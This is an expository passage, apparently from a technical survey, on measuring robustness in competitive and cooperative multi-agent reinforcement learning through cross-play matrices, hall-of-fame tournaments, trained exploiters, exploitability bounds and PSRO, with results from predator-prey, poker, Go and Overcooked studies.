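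Stanley and Miikkulainen say that this takes far fewer comparisons than a master tournament but give no count, though their results allow an estimate. A run of 500 generations has 500 champions, which form 124,750 pairs. Their 13 main runs ended with about 15 dominant strategies on average, so a typical run needed at most about 7,500 comparisons with the list, plus 500 to choose the champions. That total is about 6% of the number of pairs, and the true figure is lower because the list starts short and many champions drop out early.

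The levels on the list also reflect real differences in strength. A network one level above another won about 50 more of their 288 games on average, and a network ten levels above won about 150 more.

The list depends on the order in which strategies appear. If rock comes first and paper second, scissors can never join because it loses to rock, although it beats paper, the current leader. A dominant strategy can therefore lose to a champion that never made the list. The rule also doesn't apply directly to predators and prey, because two prey cannot play each other.

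### Long runs with predator and prey robots

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against past ones, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including new ones. The cycling matrix above shows only local progress.

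They looked for historical and global progress in simulated wheeled robots, with one predator chasing one slightly faster prey around a walled arena for up to 100 seconds. Each population had 80 robots and evolved for 150,000 generations. They compared three algorithms, with five runs of each:

- The Standard algorithm lets 10 robots evolve for 100 generations against 10 varied opponents. It then ranks these 10 and the original 80 against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80, giving more weight to results against strong opponents. This removes robots that improved against the 10 training opponents but got worse against the rest.
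- The Simplified algorithm keeps this filter but picks the 10 opponents with the best averages, without looking for variety, and ranks robots by their plain average.
- The Vanilla algorithm evolves every robot against every opponent and has no filter.

Simione and Nolfi then held a master tournament with checkpoints 10,000 generations apart. A predator's score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the sooner it catches the prey. The final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 and 0.25 against the final prey. Predators from generation 10,000 scored about 0.1 against the final prey. Each side had therefore improved against the other's final generation.

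The table gives the last generation at which their significance tests still registered further progress:

| Algorithm | Historical, predators | Historical, prey | Global, predators | Global, prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 130,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Simplified | 140,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Vanilla | None | None | None | None |

A robot passes the historical test if it does better against old opponents than against current ones. The test compares results within one robot's row, so a difference shows that the opponents have become harder. Predators that never changed would pass if the prey kept improving. The global test gives better evidence because it compares robots from different generations against the same opponents, those from generation 150,000.

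Simione and Nolfi conclude that global progress lasted for more than 100,000 generations, but their tests support this only for the prey. Under the Standard algorithm, even predators from generation 140,000 were not significantly better than those from generation 40,000, although with only five runs the tests could easily miss a small improvement. The Vanilla results rule out large lasting gains, but averages over five runs at checkpoints 10,000 generations apart can't show whether those populations were cycling or drifting.

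They also played the final Standard robots against the final robots from the other two algorithms. Standard predators scored higher against Simplified and Vanilla prey than against Standard prey, which suggests that Standard prey are the hardest to catch. The same test with Standard prey suggests that Standard predators are the most dangerous. But as in the ROMAX experiments, pairs from the same run could explain part of the difference. Testing Standard and Simplified predators against Vanilla prey would avoid this.

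A year later, *A Framework for Learning Predator-prey Agents from Simulation to Real World* (Chen and Gao, 2020) described a much shorter experiment with three predators and one prey. The predators relied on a camera and a short-range sensor, while the prey had the position of every agent. After 100 generations, Chen and Gao played the best prey of every generation against the best predators of every generation.

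Later generations tended to do better against early opponents, but the predators' total score stopped rising around generation 50. Most captures took less than 10 of the 30 seconds available, so the score may have levelled off partly because the task had become too easy to show further improvement.

### Choosing the next opponents from tournament results

Results against past opponents can also guide training. A simple way to prevent forgetting is to keep a hall of fame, an archive of the best individual from each generation that later generations must also play. Chen and Gao drew ten past generations at random for each test, after finding that using the ten most recent did not stabilize training.

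Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, choose opponents by the results of a tournament. They build on an algorithm called GAME, which trains the two sides in turn. One side evolves against 50 fixed opponents and produces an archive of up to 1,000 policies, and 50 of these become the fixed opponents for the other side. Anne and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the 50:

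- Ranking plays all 1,000 policies against the 50 previous opponents and notes which opponents each policy finds easiest and hardest. It groups policies with similar orders and takes the one with the best average from each group. Two cats that struggle with different mice therefore end up in different groups.
- Pareto plays the same tournament but treats each previous opponent as a separate objective. It favours policies that no other policy matches or beats on all the objectives.
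- Behaviour, the original method, groups policies by what their matches look like and takes the best from each group.
- Random picks 50 policies at random.

The tournament takes 50,000 matches per generation, so Anne and colleagues gave the other two methods 50,000 extra training matches. They ran each method 20 times on three games: Pong, a chase between a fast cat and an agile mouse, and a game with two pursuers and two evaders. For the final comparison, they pooled the last 50 policies from all 80 runs of a game and played the 4,000 on each side against the 4,000 on the other. A policy's own run supplied only one in 80 of its opponents. The table gives the win rate of the best policy in each run, as a median over the 20 runs:

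| Side | Ranking | Pareto | Behaviour | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 59.8% | 59.9% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| Pong, right | 64.1% | 61.7% | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| Cat | 56.7% | 52.6% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Mouse | 87.4% | 87.7% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Pursuers | 48.0% | 45.2% | 37.5% | 41.5% |
| Evaders | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 89.1% |

The tournament methods gave the largest gains to the cats and the pursuers, the weaker sides in their games. They improved worst-case robustness much less. The pursuers' best worst-case score was 0.14 with Ranking and 0.13 with the other three methods, on a scale where 0.5 separates a win from a loss. The cats' best worst-case score rose from 0.35 with Random to 0.40 with Ranking, so every cat still lost to at least one mouse.

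Even when every policy loses to some opponent, a varied set of policies can include a winner against each one. In a typical run with Ranking, every mouse in the pool lost to at least one of the run's 50 cats, which was not the case with Random.

Most of Ranking's advantage seems to come from better opponents during training, not from a better choice of the final 50. When Anne and colleagues used Ranking to choose the final 50 for all four methods, the results were similar to the original ones. The tournament uses a third of all the matches in a run, and Anne and colleagues doubt that all of those matches are necessary.

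### Progress within one lineage

The opponents in a checkpoint matrix usually come from a single training run. If the predators in that run always chase from behind, the matrix can show perfectly steady progress even though no prey has faced an ambush. Testing against future opponents doesn't solve this problem, because later predators develop from earlier ones and may also chase only from behind.

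Training against past opponents can even make a policy weaker overall. Simione and Nolfi recall that in Nolfi and Floreano's 1998 experiments, robots that evolved against a full hall of fame got steadily better against the robots in that archive but were less effective than robots that evolved without it. Simione and Nolfi attribute this to the robots overfitting to the few distinct kinds of opponent in the archive.

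Stanley and Miikkulainen measured strength outside the lineage by playing the top strategy of each run against the dominance lists of other runs. A strategy that beats up to the 13th of 15 dominant strategies scores 13/15, or 87%. In the 13 main runs, where networks started small and grew during evolution, the top strategies averaged 91% on one another's lists. Three comparison runs used networks with a large, fixed structure. These runs also produced dominant strategies, but the best of them averaged only 40% on the main runs' lists. After 500 generations, they were only as strong as the main runs had been at about generation 24.

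Opponents from other runs are held-out adversaries, but they come from the same training method. Chen and Gao also had people steer the prey by keyboard. In simulation, the evolved predators caught these prey after 8.4 seconds on average, in line with most captures in the master tournament. With real robots, the predators took 21.6 seconds. Chen and Gao attribute part of the gap to the real cameras, which delivered five to seven frames per second instead of about ten, so the robots sometimes turned past a prey without detecting it.

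## Training a new adversary against each policy

Opponents from other training runs learned to beat other policies, so they would reveal a defender's weaknesses only by luck. The direct way to look for them is to train a new adversary against the finished defender. A simple inequality shows why this is necessary and why even a new adversary can't prove that a defender is robust.

Let T be the adversaries in the matrix and P all the adversaries that a claim of robustness covers, so that T is part of P. For every defender i,

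min over T of M(i, j) ≥ min over P of M(i, j)

This holds because every adversary in T also belongs to P, so the minimum on the right covers all the scores on the left and possibly others, and extra scores can lower a minimum but never raise it. A matrix can therefore refute a claim of worst-case robustness but cannot establish one. For example, a single column with a true escape rate of 30% disproves the claim that a prey escapes from any predator team at least 40% of the time, but even a thousand columns above 40% would not prove it.

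An exploiter is an adversary trained against one frozen defender. Adding it to T may bring the left side of the inequality much closer to the right, but the inequality still holds because the exploiter is only one member of P.

The same limit applies to comparisons between defenders. In the invented example from the first section, the lowest escape rate was 30% for prey A and 50% for prey B. Suppose an exploiter trained against B lowers its escape rate to 20%. This does not show that A is more robust, because nobody has yet trained an exploiter against A. Even if that exploiter lowers A's rate only to 28%, B could still have the higher true minimum, because the search against B may have come closer to its minimum than the search against A.

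### The procedure

Once the defender is frozen, it becomes part of the environment from the adversary's point of view. The game is then an ordinary single-agent problem, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the best response:

1. State which adversaries the claim covers, including what they can observe and do.
2. Freeze the defender and train a new adversary against it.
3. Repeat with several seeds and training settings, and save each exploiter at several training lengths.
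4. Choose the most damaging exploiter using one set of episodes, then measure the defender's score against it on fresh episodes.
5. Give every defender the same exploiter budget, and report the budget with the score.

The settings in step 3 need tuning for each defender, because settings that produce a strong exploiter against one may fail against another. If the exploiter does less damage than an adversary already in the matrix, its training has fallen short, and the existing adversary's result gives a better bound on the defender's worst-case performance.

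### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much an opponent gains by switching to a best response. For a two-player zero-sum game, let u(x, y) be the average payoff to the first player when it uses policy x and its opponent uses y. Let v be the value of the game, the first player's payoff at equilibrium. The exploitability of x is

v − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

The value v is usually unknown in a large game. It cancels when comparing two defenders in the same role, so their exploited scores are enough. It also cancels when adding the exploitability of x to that of an opposing policy y, which gives

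max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

Researchers call this sum NashConv, and half of it is the exploitability of the pair. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible for Go or full-scale poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses a learned response instead. The exploiter works like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, in which a neural network suggests moves and a tree search examines them. In card games, the search uses the frozen opponent's policy to estimate which hidden cards the opponent probably holds. A learned response can't do better against the opponent than an exact one, so the result is a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability.

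In small games, it is possible to check how tight this bound is. The table gives NashConv for two games and two policies, one that plays at random and one trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Game | Policy | Exact | Learned exploiter | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
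| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |

The exploiter fell short of the exact value by 3% to 14%, even in these tiny games. The exact measure shows that the trained policies are slightly more exploitable than random play.

A strong opponent can't replace an adversary trained to exploit the policy. Timbers and colleagues also matched the A2C policy with a nearly perfect player, computed with the CFR+ algorithm. In Leduc poker, this player won only 30% of what a best response would have won. A nearly perfect player avoids being exploited, which doesn't require it to take advantage of its opponent's mistakes. A matrix full of excellent adversaries can therefore make a defender's worst-case result look much better than it is.

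Different exploiters can also miss different things. In a version of no-limit poker with few bet sizes, Timbers and colleagues compared their method with local best response, a shallow search that relies on hand-written poker knowledge. The policies under test were simple enough for exact calculation, and the numbers are again NashConv:

| Policy | Exact | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
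|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned exploiter found only 69% of the weakness in always calling. Local best response did well there because it assumes that the opponent will call, but it found only 65% of the weakness in random play. Both methods give lower bounds on a policy's weakness, so the larger result is always the better estimate. For these three policies, the larger result is within about 1% of the exact value.

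Sometimes an exploiter finds no way to win. In chess, the exploiter beat a version of an AlphaZero-style agent saved early in training, but not the later versions. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against those versions and so had no wins to learn from. Yet the finished agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, so stronger opponents very probably existed. Timbers and colleagues suggest starting the exploiter from a network that has already learned to predict the results of the agent's games against itself, instead of from random weights.

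### How much training an exploiter needs

Exploitability alone can't distinguish a chess program that loses to one obscure line of play from one that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training the exploiter needs. In Go, their exploiter learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent no matter how many moves the agent searched, but training took much longer when the agent searched more.

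This training can take a lot of computation. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised processors for a day. In Leduc poker, computing an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning an approximate one takes 150 seconds, so learning makes sense only when the exact calculation is impossible.

In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same fixed exploiter budget to compare five methods for training policies in large zero-sum games, including Battleship and no-limit poker. At each evaluation point, they freeze the policy and train a new exploiter against it for 10,000 updates with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The exploiter has the same type of network as the policy. With their standard settings of 64 parallel games and 64 steps per game in each update, the 10,000 updates come to about 41 million steps. Their own method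 trains for 250,000 updates, so the exploiter gets 4% as many.

An equal budget doesn't make the bounds equally tight, since some policies may be harder to learn against without being any less exploitable. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are lower bounds and compare them with head-to-head matches, which give broadly the same ranking. This agreement is only modest support, because head-to-head results can badly underestimate exploitability, as they did for the nearly perfect poker player. A more direct check would be to run the same exploiter in their four smaller games and compare its results with the exact exploitability, which they can calculate there.

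Another check is to continue training the exploiter for twice as long. If the defender's score keeps falling, the original budget was too small. If the score stays level, the exploiter may have found the best response, or it may be stuck. Repeating the training with a few new seeds can sometimes show which.

### When the matrix and the exploiter disagree

The ROMAX experiments include both a cross-play matrix and newly trained adversaries for the same pursuit game. Sun and colleagues froze prey trained with ROMAX, M3DDPG and MADDPG, then trained new predators against them with three seeds. ROMAX prey had the highest return, as in the matrix. M3DDPG and MADDPG prey did about equally well against the new predators, although M3DDPG prey had the higher reward against every kind of predator in the matrix.

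M3DDPG's advantage may hold only against predators that didn't train to exploit it. Another possible explanation is the choice of exploiter. Sun and colleagues trained all the new predators with MADDPG, and in the matrix these two kinds of prey did about equally well against MADDPG predators. They differed by 0.048, less than the standard error of the difference, compared with 0.157 against ROMAX predators. The gap might have reappeared against exploiters trained with ROMAX. Sun and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that M3DDPG is sensitive to the size of its harmful step.

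The cross-play matrix also provides a minimum standard for these exploiters. Every kind of prey earned its lowest reward against ROMAX predators, so an exploiter that leaves the prey with a higher reward is a weaker adversary than one already in the matrix.

Milani and colleagues ran an exploiter test on their decision trees in the physical deception game. They define the exploitability of a team Z as

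max over π′ of U(Z, π′) − U(Z, π)

where U is the opponent's result, π is the original opponent, and π′ is any replacement. To approximate the maximum, they trained a new neural network against the frozen trees with MADDPG until it stopped improving. MAVIPER defenders had the lowest exploitability at all three tree sizes. Among the adversaries, the imitation trees did well, with MAVIPER and IVIPER similar to each other in second place. The two methods are identical for a team of one.

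The formula can mislead because it subtracts the original opponent's result. A defender paired with a weak opponent during training has a low number to subtract, so its exploitability is high even if its worst case is good. The published matrix contains an example. The table below gives the percentage of episodes in which the adversary succeeded, and takes the original opponent to be the adversary built by the same method:

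| Defenders | Original adversary | Most successful adversary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIPER | 42 | 71 | 29 |
| IVIPER | 45 | 77 | 32 |
| Imitation | 46 | 77 | 31 |
| Fitted Q | 8 | 58 | 50 |

The last column is a lower bound on exploitability that needs no new training. It makes the fitted Q defenders look the most exploitable, although the most successful adversary does worse against them than against any of the others. Someone choosing a defender needs the middle column, which gives the opponent's result after switching. Subtracting the original results does not change the total in the zero-sum NashConv formula, because the two sides' original results cancel.

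### Exploiters against strong policies

Littman's 1994 soccer experiment produced a policy that did well against fixed opponents but lost every game to a challenger trained against it. Later studies found the same weakness in much stronger agents.

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues tested simulated humanoid robots trained in contests such as wrestling and kicking a ball past a goalkeeper. They froze policies from earlier self-play research and trained adversaries against them, using less than 3% as many steps as the original policies had needed. The adversaries won reliably in several of the contests, often with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. They won because these movements put the victims in situations where the victims' policies failed, not because they played the sport better. A normal match between skilled players would not have revealed the problem.

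Wang, Gleave and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. In research first released in 2022, they trained adversaries that eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. The adversaries otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs. This is an extreme case of intransitivity, since the amateurs would have no chance against KataGo.

Timbers and colleagues' Go result, from two years earlier, is weaker evidence. They attacked an agent they had trained themselves, and their exploiter won because of a scoring convention. Most computer Go environments count dead stones that human players would remove from the board. Under human scoring, the agent would have won those games. Whether such a loss counts as a failure of the agent depends on the rules it will play under.

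*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences for KataGo: training on hand-made examples of the known weakness, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. The defences that stopped the known attacks would have looked successful in a cross-play matrix that included only those attacks.

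In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues found a comparable failure in the cooking game Overcooked. They froze an agent that scored 240 with its training partner and trained a new partner to make it do badly. The new pair scored 4.6. The frozen agent had learned to move around its partner clockwise, while the new one moved anticlockwise, so they kept blocking each other.

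### Opponents that sabotage themselves

In any game that isn't zero-sum, an exploiter trained to minimise the defender's reward may give up its own reward as well, which Lauffer and colleagues call self-sabotage. In a cooperative game, for example, the exploiter can simply refuse to work, and then no partner, however capable, could do well. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because lowering the defender's reward raises the exploiter's.

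The following small game is modelled on one of theirs. Both players receive the number in the cell:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Defender plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted exploiter always plays E. The defender then gets −1 whatever it does, so the test can't distinguish a good defender from a bad one, and the defender would learn nothing from training against this exploiter.

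Lauffer and colleagues also require the exploiter's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the defender could have had. C is the best response to A, and D is the best response to B, but E is never a best response, so this requirement rules it out. Against a defender that always plays A, the exploiter now chooses D, and the resulting score of 0 shows a real weakness. The defender can fix this by playing A and B equally often, which guarantees an average score of 0.5 against any exploiter that meets the requirement.

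Their algorithm, rational policy gradient, enforces this condition with an extra agent called a manipulator. The exploiter trains only to maximise its own reward while playing with the manipulator. The manipulator trains to make the exploiter learn habits that work badly with the frozen defender, by calculating how a change in its own policy would alter the exploiter's next learning step. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the exploiter with the defender. In the Overcooked example, moving anticlockwise is a sensible habit with a partner that does the same.

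Sabotage can also distort an ordinary cross-play matrix. Some methods try to produce varied agents by rewarding each one for doing well with its own partner and badly with the others. CoMeDi, one of these methods, includes a measure meant to prevent sabotage, but in a small Overcooked kitchen its agents scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues found that agents paired with the wrong partner stood in front of the plate dispenser, which made their strategies look completely incompatible in the matrix. With rational policy gradient, agents trained for the same kind of variety scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. That kitchen apparently leaves little room for strategies that really conflict, and the gap between CoMeDi's scores came from its training objective.

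Even an exploiter that meets the rationality condition can miss the worst case. Lauffer and colleagues attacked several agents in a game where two players collect coins and earn a reward when their colours match, without seeing each other's position. One rational attack looked for the partner with which the agent scored lowest. The other looked for the largest regret, meaning a partner with which another agent did well and the tested agent did badly. The table gives the tested agent's average reward:

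| How the agent trained | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack on score | Rational attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| In a varied population | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| To reduce regret | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted attack gives every agent zero because its partner collects no coins. Self-play looks as good as any other method under the attack on score, but the attack on regret found a partner that cut the self-play agent's score to 0.16. Both attacks search for rational partners, so the attack on score should have found that partner or one that lowered the score further. It probably got stuck during training. The lowest score in each row is the best available bound on that agent's worst-case score, and by that measure the order of the four agents is reversed.

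The condition isn't always appropriate. A vandal may be willing to lose points to cause damage, so a claim of robustness against vandals requires testing with an unrestricted exploiter. A restricted exploiter is more informative about ordinary partners and competitors. The same choice arises in Simple Tag, where collecting touches and hurting the prey are different aims. A report should therefore state which reward the exploiter used.

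### Turning exploiters into new columns

An exploiter that succeeds is also useful for training. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, build a cross-play matrix in this way:

1. Start with a few policies on each side and play them against one another to fill the matrix.
2. Choose a mixture of the policies on each side, for example a Nash equilibrium of the matrix.
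3. For each side, train a new policy against the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies as a row and a column, play the missing matches, and return to step 2.

In PSRO, the new column is an approximate best response to a mixture of defenders, while an ordinary exploiter is trained against one defender. If the best responses in step 3 were exact and neither side could gain from a new policy, the mixtures would be an equilibrium of the full game. Because the responses are learned, a round without improvement may mean only that training failed to find a better policy, as happened with the exploiter in chess.

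PSRO can need many rounds because in the worst case it has to add every deterministic strategy. Yu and colleagues ran it for 25 rounds in most games, and it often learned more slowly than their own method. PSRO also produces a mixture of policies instead of a single one, so they trained one network to imitate the mixture. Such a network needs its own exploiter test because small imitation errors can create weaknesses that the mixture didn't have.

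*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) adapts PSRO to a computer-security game called FlipIt, in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource over 100 time steps. A player earns one point for each step in control, loses two for taking the resource, and loses one for checking who has it. Neither player automatically sees the other's moves. The method, Flip-PSRO, trains one defender against a pool of five scripted attackers. After each round, it tests the defender against the whole pool and can then give more training time to the attackers the defender does worst against.

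In the main experiments, the attackers are fixed scripts, so these experiments leave out the part of PSRO that trains new attackers. An optional version adds earlier learned policies to the pool. The table gives the defender's reward against the five scripts, with averages recalculated from the individual scores:

| Defender | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | 23.7 |
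| Best scripted defender | 13.8 | −4.9 |
| Trained against one attacker after another | 23.4 | 9.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, equal weights | 25.8 | 9.3 |
| Flip-PSRO, weighted by gap to the specialist | 26.9 | 22.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, weighted by control of the resource (50% target) | 31.1 | 16.4 |

Weighting by control gives the best average of the single defenders, and weighting by the gap to the specialist gives the best minimum. (For the gap-weighted defender, Cadet and colleagues print an average of 28.9, which doesn't match its five scores.)

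The defenders also faced seven attackers absent from training. The best Flip-PSRO defender averaged about 32, compared with 14 for the defender trained against one attacker after another. All seven attackers were variants of the training scripts with different timing, yet the equally weighted Flip-PSRO defender scored −11.0 against one that struck six times in a row instead of three. An exploiter trained against the finished defender could choose its own timing and would probably find more such weaknesses.

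Once an adversary joins the training pool, it is no longer held out. This happened to the learned attacker when Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against it. A new exploiter trained against the retrained defender may do as much damage as the old one, as happened to the Go defences that stopped only the known attacks.

The final test therefore needs exploiters that begin training after the defender is finished, with at least as large a training budget as those in the training loop. Some should use a different learning algorithm, since the defender may have adapted to the kinds of strategies that its earlier opponents' algorithm tends to produce. If researchers retrain the defender in response to these exploiters, the exploiters become part of its training too, and the next version must be tested against new ones.
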